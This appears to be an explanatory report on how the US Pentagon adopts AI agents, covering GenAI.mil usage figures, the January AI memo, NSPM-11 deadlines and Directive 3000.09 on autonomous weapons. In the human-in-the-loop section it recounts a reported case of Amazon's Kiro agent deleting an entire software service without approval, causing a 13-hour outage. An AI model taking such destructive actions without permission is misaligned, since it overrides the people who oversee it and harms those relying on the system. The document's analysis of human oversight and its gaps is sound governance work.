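# AI agents in military and intelligence work: writing the rules and deciding what people still do

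## What military AI agents are and how far they have spread

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that plans steps toward a goal, uses software tools, observes the results and continues with little or no prompting. "Agentic AI" is the general name for such agents and for groups of them working together. Armed forces now use or plan to use them for tasks ranging from filling in travel forms to offering commanders a choice of targets. The best documented case is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. In March 2026 it gave all three million of its personnel a tool for building their own agents, but it is taking longer to decide what those agents may do and what people must still do themselves.

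### How an agent works

A unit writes an after-action report to record what happened in an exercise or operation and what it should learn. An officer who uses a chatbot for this has to find the notes, paste them in, ask for a draft and do everything that comes after it. The officer can instead give an agent the goal of producing the report. The agent might search a shared drive for the unit's logs, find nothing for the second day, look elsewhere, write a draft, check it against the required format and email it to the staff. After-action reports are among the most popular uses of agents on the Pentagon's unclassified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

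*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic agent design with four parts. The model interprets the request and picks the next action. The tools are whatever the agent can call on, such as a search function, a database, an email account or, in a military headquarters, perhaps a sensor. The memory holds the work so far and, in many designs, material from earlier sessions and earlier users. The fourth part, a control loop, calls the model, carries out the action the model picked, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is finished. The loop can also hand pieces of the job to further agents, each with its own loop.

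Most of what makes agents hard to govern follows from that loop. Each result becomes the input to the next step, so an incorrect log read at step two affects every later step, and two runs of the same request can produce quite different results. An agent with lasting memory also changes as people use it. Richard and colleagues point out that the version tested one week may differ from the version in service the next, even without an announced change.

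Older military AI did much less. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applied image recognition to drone video. Analysts at the time were spending sixteen-hour days watching the feeds, as Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and Maven's software alerted them when an object of interest appeared. Software of that kind puts a label on a picture and stops. A person decides what the label means and what to do next. (Maven has since grown into a large command platform.)

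Companies disagree about what separates a chatbot from an agent. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the definitions that leading firms publish. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. This disagreement affects any count of agents, because a saved set of instructions for drafting award citations may be an agent under one definition and a chatbot under another.

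### Three kinds of use

The Pentagon divides its AI projects into enterprise (office work), intelligence (analysis) and warfighting (operations). These need different rules because mistakes in them have different consequences.

In office work, an agent drafts or summarises text, searches policy documents or fills in forms. Its mistakes usually just need correcting, though it could also expose personal or sensitive data. Rules for handling records and information already exist, and much of the work of governing these agents is applying them.

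An AI agent that gathers and sifts reports for an intelligence analyst affects a judgement that other people will act on, and readers of the finished product cannot easily redo the search to see what the agent left out. Rules for these agents have to cover sourcing and how analysts state uncertainty. American agencies have standards for both, but they wrote them for human authors.

Operations cover planning, cyber operations and the direction of forces, up to the use of force itself, so mistakes can kill people. One example is Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

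The three categories overlap. Another popular agent on the unclassified network drafts "staff estimates", which set out what a unit would need to carry out an operation. Stanley told the House subcommittee that office agents were giving personnel real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Both uses run on an office platform, but can inform operational decisions. Eight companies have also agreed to supply their models on secret networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Rules based on the software platform will therefore leave out some uses that rules based on the task would cover.

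### In the loop and on the loop

Nearly every proposal for controlling these systems uses two phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervising person steps in. If the agent that drafted the after-action report waits for the officer to press "send", the officer is in the loop. If it will send the report at five o'clock unless the officer cancels, the officer is on the loop.

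If the person does nothing, nothing goes out in the first case and everything goes out in the second. The second arrangement therefore depends on someone watching, understanding what they see and having time to act.

Both phrases describe a single action, but an agent takes many. The officer may approve the email without having approved the agent's choice of logs. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses its own sources in effect shares in the decision, because that choice determines what the commander can reason about. A claim that there is a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which action the human has to approve.

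Breaking Defense recounts a civilian case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an AI agent could act without anyone's permission. Kiro, an agent at Amazon's cloud business, purportedly deleted an entire software service in order to rebuild it, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Requiring approval for deletions alone would have made the agent wait for a person's decision.

### The growth of GenAI.mil

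Most of the Pentagon's known agents run on GenAI.mil, a web portal that opened in December 2025 and gives personnel access to commercial AI models. The Department of War certified the portal's tools for Impact Level 5, a security rating for sensitive but unclassified data. Google's Gemini was the first model available there. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

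Leaders pushed hard for people to use GenAI.mil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in his introductory letter that he expected "every member of the department to log in", according to the Air Force's Personnel Center in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Staff losses and heavier workloads added pressure from below. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" to a resignation programme while the war with Iran added work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

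About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the portal opened. The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Stanley testified on 14 May that it had more than 1.2 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026), which Stanley heads, put the number at more than 1.6 million on 26 June. A few days later Stanley put it at 1.7 million, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

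These figures mostly count everyone who has *ever* used the portal, so they can only rise, and they include people who tried it only once. Officials have contradicted one another about daily use. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of one and a half million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September his colleague James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Mazol's figure is the better guide because he, unlike Michael, separated daily users from everyone who had ever used the portal.

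Prompt counts show a similar pattern. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites an official count of 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That averages about 44 prompts per user since December, and heavy users must account for a large share of the total.

One later figure is inconsistent with all of this. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more people had used the portal in a week than Mazol said had ever used it. Either one of the two figures was out of date or they count different things.

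The agents date from 10 March 2026, when Google added a tool called Agent Designer. The user describes a task in ordinary language and the tool builds an agent to do it. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, suggested using agents to draft papers for meetings and break large projects into checklists. The Department of War's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, added that users could share their agents with their teams "for immediate deployment".

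By mid-April, less than five weeks later, personnel had built more than 103,000 agents, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. The official also gave the only public figures that are informative about use. The agents had run 1.1 million sessions, each being one use of one agent by one person, and were then averaging about 180,000 a week, or fewer than two per agent. Since a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, many others must have sat idle. The weekly figure is also lower than the average since launch, which was at least 220,000. Perhaps people built agents out of curiosity and did not come back to them.

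Later counts of agents do not line up with this one, or with each other:

| Date (2026) | Agents | Wording | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | over 103,000 | "built" | Pentagon official, to Breaking Defense |
| May | "hundreds of thousands" | deployed | Department of War |
| 14 May | over 60,000 | "deployed" through an "Agent Factory" | Stanley, to Congress |
| 26 June | "hundreds of thousands" | deployed | CDAO |
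| About 30 June | more than 100,000 | "custom" agents | Stanley, reported by Edwards |

The April figure of 103,000 may count all the agents people built, and the 60,000 in Stanley's testimony only those they put to work. But the press releases give a number several times higher than Stanley's for agents "deployed." Without a published definition of the word, nobody outside the department can tell which number is wrong. Stanley's testimony deserves some extra weight because he gave it to the committee that oversees his office.

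The largest claims come from pages sponsored by Google, which sells the product. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* puts the total at more than half a million agents, with over 40,000 in the first week. Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage* reports that Gemini has 1.7 million daily users, but officials gave that figure for everyone who had ever used the portal, so it looks like a mislabelled total. Neither number is strong evidence on its own.

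No count measures how well the agents work. Two of the programme's promoters have offered anecdotes. Glassman said that one short-staffed team used the portal to write its best report to Congress in five years, and Michael described such reports taking five hours instead of 200. Glassman conceded that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they gave up typewriters.

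### Agents first, rules afterwards

Officials dispute that the portal lacks rules. Michael said in June that the rules on AI had been unclear before the launch, "so we just blew through that", and that the department had since written clear policies. He compared these to rules about what employees should not look up in a web browser. The comparison works well enough for a chatbot, but less well for an agent that a sergeant builds in an afternoon and shares with forty colleagues, who will rely on its choice of sources without having seen how the sergeant set it up.

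New software can wait up to two years for the Pentagon's authority to operate, by Stanley's estimate, but agents on GenAI.mil run under an existing approval, which is why they can appear by the thousand. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said this approval shows that the system meets "rigorous security controls" and sits within "clear operational boundaries". Secure data handling is useful, but the approval does not tell a staff officer which tasks to keep away from an agent or who is responsible for a bad estimate. Training lags too, with 50,000 people signed up by June, about one for every thirty users, and a waiting list.

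It has also become harder to find out who is in charge. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, and its redesigned website dropped the details of its priorities and structure (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The site now lists two officials. In September, Stanley had said that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they do. By then, its personnel had been building agents for six months.

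## Finding out who must write which rules, and by when

Defense Secretary Hegseth, President Donald Trump and Congress have ordered different offices to write rules by different deadlines. Anyone drafting rules for agents has to satisfy all of these orders, and the most emphatic one is to move faster.

### The January memo

Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a six-page memo he signed on 9 January, set up seven "pace-setting projects", two of them about agents. Enterprise Agents is to build a "playbook" for developing and deploying office agents quickly and securely. Agent Network, which will offer commanders targeting options, covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Hegseth asked Agent Network for development and experiments but, in the unclassified text,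 not for a playbook. The only instructions he commissioned specifically for agents therefore cover office work, where mistakes usually matter least.

Hegseth directed the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A rule that approves one named model after a long test will therefore soon be out of date. Rules are more likely to last if they are based on the task and what the agent can access, since those stay the same when the supplier changes the model. Testing must either fit into the 30 days or continue after people have begun to rely on the new version.

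Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". His list of likely barriers includes test and evaluation, certification, and the authority to operate that new software needs. Most of what a Pentagon drafter writes is non-statutory, because it rests on the department's own authority rather than an act of Congress. As the memo is written, the board could set nearly all of it aside. Drafters can protect a requirement by citing the statute behind it, if there is one. Otherwise, they can at least specify in the rule who may waive it and require a written record of any waiver.

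The CDAO also has to make sure that all the department's AI policy, including existing guidance, agrees with the memo, which contains a new account of "responsible AI". Hegseth wanted models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, and he ordered contract terms to match. He neither mentioned nor revoked the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, so a drafter has to work with both those principles and the memo.

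Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. In that sense, he was telling staff to field systems that may not do quite what people ask of them. But elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" describes plans and policies that agree with one another, so he may have meant that offices should not wait for everyone else to agree. Either way, the sentence creates a presumption in favour of speed. He gave no evidence about the size of either risk, so a drafter has room to argue that a particular task is an exception.

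Most of the memo's deadlines concern supplying AI. The service chiefs and combatant commanders had 30 days to name an AI integration lead, and the CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity". Hegseth set no deadline for updating old guidance to match the memo or for writing rules on what agents may do. He asked the CDAO to create measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and impact on the mission, but not of errors or incidents.

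### NSPM-11, task by task

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems. That legal category includes classified networks and the systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. The memorandum sets deadlines for 11 tasks. Four were due after 90 days, on 3 September, and seven after 120 days, on 3 October.

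| Due (2026) | Task | Who owes it | What the text provides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, and then review it every year | Defense Secretary | Nothing |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems; budget director | Nothing |
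| 3 September | Annex on sensitive issues | No owner named | Classified |
| 3 September | Roadmap for access to computing power, including a range for testing AI | President's science adviser; budget director | Nothing |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing of the newest models from several suppliers | Defense Secretary; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence elements | Nothing |
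| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect leading AI from theft and copying | Defense and Energy Secretaries; Director of National Intelligence; head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing |
| 3 October | Start of shared data and model exchanges | The same four officials | Nothing |
| 3 October | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the federal personnel office | Nothing |
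| 3 October | Training curriculum on AI for national security | Defense Secretary; Director of National Intelligence | Nothing |
| 3 October | Strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | Defense Secretary; Director of National Intelligence; head of the NSA | White House review, then publication |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Defense Secretary, through the head of the NSA; Director of National Intelligence | White House review, then publication "where appropriate" |

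The deadlines come in an awkward order. The weapons directive and the governance policy were due a month before the testing methods, though it would make sense for both to rely on those methods. The curriculum is meant to teach people to use AI "in accordance with applicable guidance", but much of that guidance still has to change. The rules that a staff officer will read come last, because under the memorandum each agency updates its own policies only after the September guidance is out. Any delay in that guidance therefore delays the updates too. Trump set no deadline for them, but he required every agency to review the results each year.

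Trump's NSPM-11 immediately rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024, and "associated guidance", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. That guidance almost certainly includes the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which Biden's officials wrote because the memorandum required it. The framework committed the government to obey international humanitarian law and human rights law when it used AI or used force informed by AI. Those legal obligations do not depend on the framework, and Directive 3000.09 stayed in force. But from June until the new governance policy appears, agencies have no common framework for AI in national security systems.

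Drafters who are short of time can work from the civilian rules in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21. Trump cited the memorandum and asked for the new policy to match those rules as far as appropriate. The memorandum requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and make sure that people can intervene.

NSPM-11 does not mention AI agents. Its nearest thing to a rule on supervising them is the requirement that systems be "controllable", which means that someone can monitor the system and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop, so an agent that acted without anyone's approval would meet the definition as long as a person could see what it was doing and correct it. The phrase "human oversight" occurs once, where the memorandum criticizes America's competitors for having little regard for it.

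The public text also defines "AI incident response", covering both malfunctions and attacks, but none of its tasks uses the term. The classified annex may use it. If it doesn't, each agency decides who must report an incident, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and to whom.

### What has come out

Both deadlines had passed by early December. There was no clear public evidence that Hegseth had issued the new Directive 3000.09, that the committee and the budget office had issued the governance policy, or that anyone had postponed either deadline. The Pentagon published the 2023 version of the directive, so it would normally publish a new one too.

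A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which sets out the governance structure of the Committee on National Security Systems, the body that must write the governance policy. The memorandum also rescinded two earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov. The committee therefore had to adapt to new terms of reference during the 90 days it was given to write the policy.

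The lack of public news about the October tasks is weak evidence that agencies missed the deadline. Agencies can change their purchasing steps or open a data exchange without announcing it. The risk strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials before publication, so the responsible offices could have met the deadline without having published anything yet. Someone drafting rules inside the government would do better to ask the responsible office than to wait for a press release.

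The instructions in the annex to NSPM-11 and in the annex Hegseth attached to his January memo are classified. A drafter who is not cleared to read them cannot tell whether a new rule contradicts them, and needs a reviewer who is cleared.

Two other documents could be mistaken for responses to the 11 dated tasks. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August, three days before the first deadline, and it took effect on 8 September. That guidance does not correspond to any of the tasks. In March, before NSPM-11 existed, ISOO, the federal office that oversees the classification system, issued guidance on handling classified and other controlled information in AI tools (ISOO, 2026). Both documents matter to anyone writing rules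 for agents, since an agent may write code or read classified files.

The list of assignments has kept growing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took charge in October of a new White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton already shared responsibility for six of the seven October tasks.

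### A committee for more advanced systems

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that existed when the act passed, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). It must also forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing with it and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

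Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff. Its members are senior officials with other full-time jobs, so people in their offices will do the writing. Some of those people will also be working on the tasks in NSPM-11.

The future systems the committee is studying may also be in use soon. If the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day target, a model more advanced than anything Congress had seen in December 2025 could be running thousands of agents before the committee reports. The committee's policy would then overlap with the governance policy for systems already in use, and someone would have to decide which one prevails.

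### Who is available to write

The best evidence on drafting capacity comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent to Congress on 14 October 2026. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its work on making AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department divided that work into 64 tasks and assigned each to an office. The CDAO was to provide policy and guidance, and the services and defence agencies were to carry them out.

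In April 2026 the CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length. That left about 55% complete. A departmental plan had set targets of 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026, which closed on 30 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). To reach the 2026 target, offices that had finished 35 tasks in nearly four years would have had to finish another 19 in about five months. The count is also a poor measure of safety. GAO found that the CDAO tracked finished tasks but had no way of measuring whether Responsible AI was taking hold, Bureaucracy Times reports.

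*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's finding that the CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured. The ten posts date from a 2023 memo, more than two years before GenAI.mil opened, so even a fully staffed division would be at a size chosen before the department had any of these agents.

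The Responsible AI Working Council, where offices are supposed to solve shared problems, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO they had other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own governance system and struggled to find out what other parts of the department were doing, and the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan. The council has existed since May 2021 but still has no charter to set its members' duties and how often they meet.

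More than three people are writing the Pentagon's AI rules. The CDAO also has a Policy Branch, whose officials told GAO that they planned to write new policy and adjust existing policy. They use "sandboxes", joint exercises that compare a particular use of AI with existing policy to find gaps. Policy officials outside the CDAO are responsible for Directive 3000.09. The Responsible AI Division worked on assessment, testing and monitoring, so the empty posts raise more doubt about whether anyone can check that a rule works than about how fast the department can write one.

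Some capacity also exists in the services, agencies and commands. Of the ten that GAO surveyed, nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities, according to Bot Mutiny. GAO asked each about a single use of AI and warned that the results do not generalise. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and design of suppliers' proprietary models. A rule would therefore fail if it required staff to use those tools on classified systems or to document how those proprietary models work.

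CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, a month before personnel could build their own agents. By mid-April, there were more than 103,000 of these agents. The two numbers measure different things, since all of GenAI.mil might count as a single use. Still, a central office that reviews uses one at a time could perhaps keep up with a few hundred, but not with a hundred thousand, so rules for agents will have to work mainly through default permissions and commanders who check their own units.

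The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. The CDAO, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, is now responsible for carrying them out. Its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025. Since then the office has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board. The same official oversees both the people who write safeguards and the board that can waive them. Disputes between the two may end quickly, but the losing side has to appeal to someone above its own superior.

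### Whether haste helps

The case for tight deadlines rests largely on what happened without them. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and took just over ten years to reissue it. An annual review would at least catch a definition that no longer fits. The Pentagon's Responsible AI plan was careful and slow, and nearly half of it remained undone. Michael's account of GenAI.mil also supports the case, since he describes clear rules arriving after the launch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) similarly presents NSPM-11 as a response to "surging demand" that will also keep systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

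The same history weakens the argument, because the 64 tasks also had owners and completion targets but slipped anyway, in an office where most posts were empty. Neither Hegseth nor Trump assigned staff to do the drafting when they set the new deadlines. NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical experts, which may eventually help, but few people whom an agency began recruiting in June would have been at work by September.

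Critics expect the rules to approve whatever is already in use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) calls the memorandum a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The privacy group EPIC goes further, complaining in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

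These are judgements about the administration's intentions. A more practical concern is that drafters have to write rules for agents their colleagues already depend on. Forbidding a popular agent immediately disrupts a short-staffed office, while the harm from allowing it is uncertain and may never be discovered. Hegseth's instruction to align guidance with a memo about speed also encourages drafters to allow it.

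The critics' account fits the order of events for office agents, since the tool for building them came before the rules. It is too early to say whether it fits for weapons, where a directive was already in place and the update could tighten or loosen it. Better evidence would be a new rule that led someone to withdraw or restrict an agent already in service, or a count of how often the Barrier Removal Board has waived such rules. Hegseth's memo does not require the board to publish its decisions.

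## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Anyone writing rules for agents has to decide early which systems the rules cover. For weapons, the Pentagon addresses this in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). But many agents never control a weapon, and the directive might not apply to them even when their work determines what a weapon hits.

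### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target. An *autonomous weapon system*, once a person switches it on, "can select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* should engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

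The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection. A "specific target group" has to be a particular set, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, including whether the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and whether it accounts for risks to anyone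 who is not a target. By the second review, testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. This requirement would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to field new AI models within 30 days of their release. So far the conflict is hypothetical. When the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* appeared in April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

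Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, by striking objects such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

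These weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on testing, design and human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees, with the reason and expected duration.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 reissue, said the directive did not cover science and technology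 work and did "not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how strict it is. When reporters asked repeatedly in 2023 whether the Pentagon had approved any, officials declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

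### Human judgment without a human in the loop

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as a system that needs no further approval from anyone.

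The standard requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They can exercise that judgment before launch, when they choose the weapon, the area and the time. For example, a commander might send out a drone to attack any air-defence radar it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next half hour. With proper testing and senior approval, the drone could comply even though nobody approves the individual strikes. Under another clause, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits must stop or get more input from an operator, which implies that it may continue without input while it stays within them.

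The directive does not define "appropriate levels". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. They had a point, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve each interception. But a standard with no minimum gives a reviewer little basis for rejecting a weapon. A rule on agents that borrows the phrase should also specify who has to decide, what they decide and what information they must see first.

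The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not done so. The Pentagon could change that practice without amending the directive.

No text of the update due on 3 September 2026 had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

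The last revision is a poor guide to the next. Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. The Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to deploy by clarifying the review. This time the president ordered the revision, with a short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or curtail human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

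The clauses that will show who was right are the human judgment standard, the four exemptions, the waiver, and the requirement that weapons go through realistic testing however the Pentagon buys them. For people writing rules about agents, the most important clause is the exclusion of systems that are not weapons.

### Agents that choose targets but fire nothing

An agent might read intelligence reports and rank fifty possible targets for a commander. The directive applies to it only if it is part of a weapon system. The directive takes that term from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines it as a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services it needs. One official could argue that the ranking software is related equipment. Another could answer that it is a general planning tool, since it is used with many weapons and isn't part of any of them.

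Counting the agent as part of a weapon system would not trigger the senior review by the three officials as long as an operator selects the targets. The system would still be semi-autonomous, because such systems may point out possible targets, and semi-autonomous weapons skip that review. The classification would instead determine whether the directive's other requirements apply to the agent. These include testing against an enemy who is trying to defeat the system, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that staff can audit.

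Mistakes made before anyone fires a weapon can kill people. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not attribute the label to an AI system, but an agent ranking targets from the same data could have made the same mistake, and testing the missile would not have revealed it.

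CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is "the software that commands one". CSIS argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the command software, which combines sensor feeds and assigns targets, and will soon do so without an operator's approval. The main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and a single small attack drone can need three to six people. Armies that operate drones on this scale have a strong incentive to let software coordinate them.

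This makes sense for software that can order a strike. The existing definition arguably covers such software already, since it depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, but the new wording would settle the matter. The change helps less with an agent that ranks targets, which falls outside both the current and proposed definitions because it does not engage them.

CSIS then states that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much broader test. It would include the ranking agent, but also an agent that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. If all of these counted as autonomous weapons, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review each one twice. CSIS does not explain how they would manage so many reviews, and most of its other recommendations are about fielding autonomous systems faster.

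In July, Just Security published an argument for a smaller fix. In its best example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack on a specific target group, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. It is also unclear whether the commander is responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target. Target lists that agents maintain raise the same problem, because an approval can remain in force after the situation that justified it has changed.

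A weapon's category can also depend on how people choose to use it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. If so, the drones are semi-autonomous only because of a design choice and a procedure. An AI agent can change category even more easily, because one that recommends strikes may need only one more tool to launch them. A sensible rule would therefore require a new review whenever anyone adds a tool to a targeting agent.

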